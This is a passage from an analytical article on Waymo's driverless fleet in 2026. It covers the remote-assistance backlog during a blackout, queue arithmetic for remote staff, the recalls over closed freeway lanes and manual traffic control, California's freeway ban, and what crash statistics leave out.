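| 1 hour | 16.7 | 720 | 280 | 23 minutes |
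| 12 minutes | 83.3 | 144 | 856 | 71 minutes |

In the last row, 12 people can answer 12 requests a minute. If each car asks after every 12 minutes of driving, 144 moving cars produce that many requests, so the other 856 end up stopped. More than half the fleet would be stopped within the first 12 minutes. Even doubling the requests would stop more than a quarter of the cars, although 12 people were more than enough on an ordinary day.

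These numbers probably understate the problem, because a stopped car can block others, which then send their own requests for help. Smith noticed this in images from the blackout and speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate. Other possible explanations were that wireless communications had failed or that the cars had rejected all of the remote staff's suggestions. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation but does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

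Each car's request may have been sensible on its own. The rule for deciding when to ask assumes that the burden of a question is known, but in a backlog each question lengthens the wait for all the others. A car that will wait an hour in the middle of a junction should need a much stronger reason to ask than one that will wait a minute. The operator could tell its cars how long the queue is, so that they ask only when an answer matters most, or pull over before they ask.

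### Waymo's correction

Waymo could have kept many more people on duty, but in the example above, about nine in ten of the 83 would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The company mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that a car can attribute a dark signal to a power cut and cross with fewer checks. If this eliminated nine in ten of the blackout requests, the example's 12 people could again keep all 1,000 cars moving.

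Suspending service early would have a similar effect. If 900 of the 1,000 cars parked at the kerb when the blackout began, the other 100 would produce only the normal number of requests. The streets would stay clear, though passengers would lose most of the service.

Waymo also told the supervisors that it had created a way to put urgent problems first. In the example, a car blocking an ambulance would wait more than an hour if the 12 people answered requests in the order they arrived, but someone would be free within a few seconds if that car's request moved to the front. This works only if the company knows which car is blocking the ambulance, so it also has to answer the emergency hotline.

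Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these changes are enough. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many cars each remote operator covers, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Information about power cuts also does not help with other emergencies. An earthquake, for example, may damage roads and cut the connection to remote staff.

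Fewer checks could also let more mistakes through. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a four-way stop would be the wrong rule. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to manual traffic control. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Nothing published connects that collision with the change after the blackout, but it shows why checking with a human about a particular junction may still be useful even when the car has information about the outage.

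### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began to offer passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Within six months, its cars were driving into construction zones. The main public record is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The first three rows of the table come from this report. The last two come from the November recall, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

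| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | – |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then updated its software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated its software on 6 November |
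| 9 November | 3 | California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. NHTSA's report dates the gradual return to freeways to 25 June, while Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, puts it in late July. By October, cars were entering construction zones again. The 6 November update was meant to make cars encounter closed lanes less often, but three days later three more cars drove past cones into closed lanes.

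These repeated failures are evidence that Waymo's fixes did not cover enough of the ways a freeway can be closed. The June update may still have helped. The reports don't give the number of closures that cars handled correctly before and after it, and Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited two incidents in its order. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a department spokesperson calls Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

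The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

The three cars near Burlingame show a second way in which a fleet's problems occur together. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misinterprets a closure, the next is likely to do the same, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly. As a result, many cars made the same request during the blackout, and several made the same mistake on the freeway. A company can benefit from this if it notices the first mistake quickly, because one message about the closure could keep every other car away.

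### Whether the cars recognised the closures

The opposite failures might have a common cause. The cars on the freeway may also have requested help and received no answer in time. Alternatively, their software may have been highly confident that they were in the correct lane. There is incomplete evidence on whether the cars detected a problem, and almost none on whether they requested help.

According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs closing the ramps and drove past them. The filing attributes the Bay Area entries in May to the software wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so a car may have missed the cones, or noticed them and treated something else as more dangerous. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who thought the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. That suggests some difficulty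 with the scene, but a passenger can't tell what the software had detected.

The November recall also suggests a recognition problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This description again combines a failure to recognize with a failure to avoid, and the reports don't separate the two for each car.

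It is unknown whether any of the cars asked for help. The NHTSA filing doesn't mention any requests before or during the April and May entries, and news reports on the November recall don't mention any either. The filing does say that Waymo's changes would "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a construction zone, which suggests that remote staff could previously do too little at that point.

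The remedy would depend on the answer. If a car doesn't detect a closure, it won't request help, so extra staff and a more cautious threshold for requesting help would achieve little. It needs better perception or a list of closures supplied in advance. If it detects the cones but gives more weight to avoiding another hazard, Waymo would need to change those priorities. If it requested help but got no timely answer, Waymo would have a staffing problem like the one in the blackout.

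Help also has to arrive much faster on a freeway. In the example above, an answer takes a minute, and a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers more than a mile in that time. It can't safely stop in a fast lane to wait, so it has to request help well before the closure or slow down early. Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. This would give both the software and the remote staff more time, but not if the car fails to detect the zone.

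### The safety record and new conditions

Waymo's strongest defence is its record on crashes. Sataua reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. If these figures are right, withdrawing the cars altogether could lead to more deaths, because more people would travel in cars with human drivers.

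Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the figures don't settle the matter because the software and vehicles keep changing. Miles driven in 2023 are weaker evidence about a car running late-2026 software. Cursor faces the same difficulty when it tests a coding model that it keeps retraining, though Waymo has far more data.

The crash record also leaves out most of the harm in these two cases, since a car can delay an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing. Waymo says that none of the 11 cars that entered closed lanes in October and November crashed either, but 11 safe outcomes are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if we treat each entry as independent, the crash risk could still be as high as about 24% per entry. Construction workers are the most exposed to this risk, and they have no say in whether to accept it.

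An average over all driving can hide poor performance in rare conditions, as an average error rate can for a robot that asks for help. Waymo's cars might be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still handle a closed lane badly. The school bus cases are another example. According to Claims Journal, federal investigators are examining nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after a software update that was supposed to prevent them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, another uncommon hazard, which Waymo reviewed after an empty car encountered an impassable one in April.

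As Waymo expands, its fleet encounters such conditions more often. The company introduces its service to a city in stages, starting with closed-course trials and then testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Testing can reveal differences that are present every day, such as unfamiliar road layouts, but it is less likely to include a citywide blackout, an unusual pattern of cones or an officer who disappears behind a lorry. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations for which they have no script.

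Growth also increases the number of vehicles that can fail together. In the queue example, a fleet of 5,000 cars would need about 42 staff under normal demand and more than 400 during a shift that affected every car. A blackout in one city would affect only some of a national fleet, so a company operating in many cities can share its remote staff among them. Sharing staff wouldn't help with a faulty software update, which could affect every city at once.

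Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its markets: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that rides on surface streets continue as normal and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. At the start of December 2026, the company was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes and was keeping driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. California has set no date for their return and first wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.
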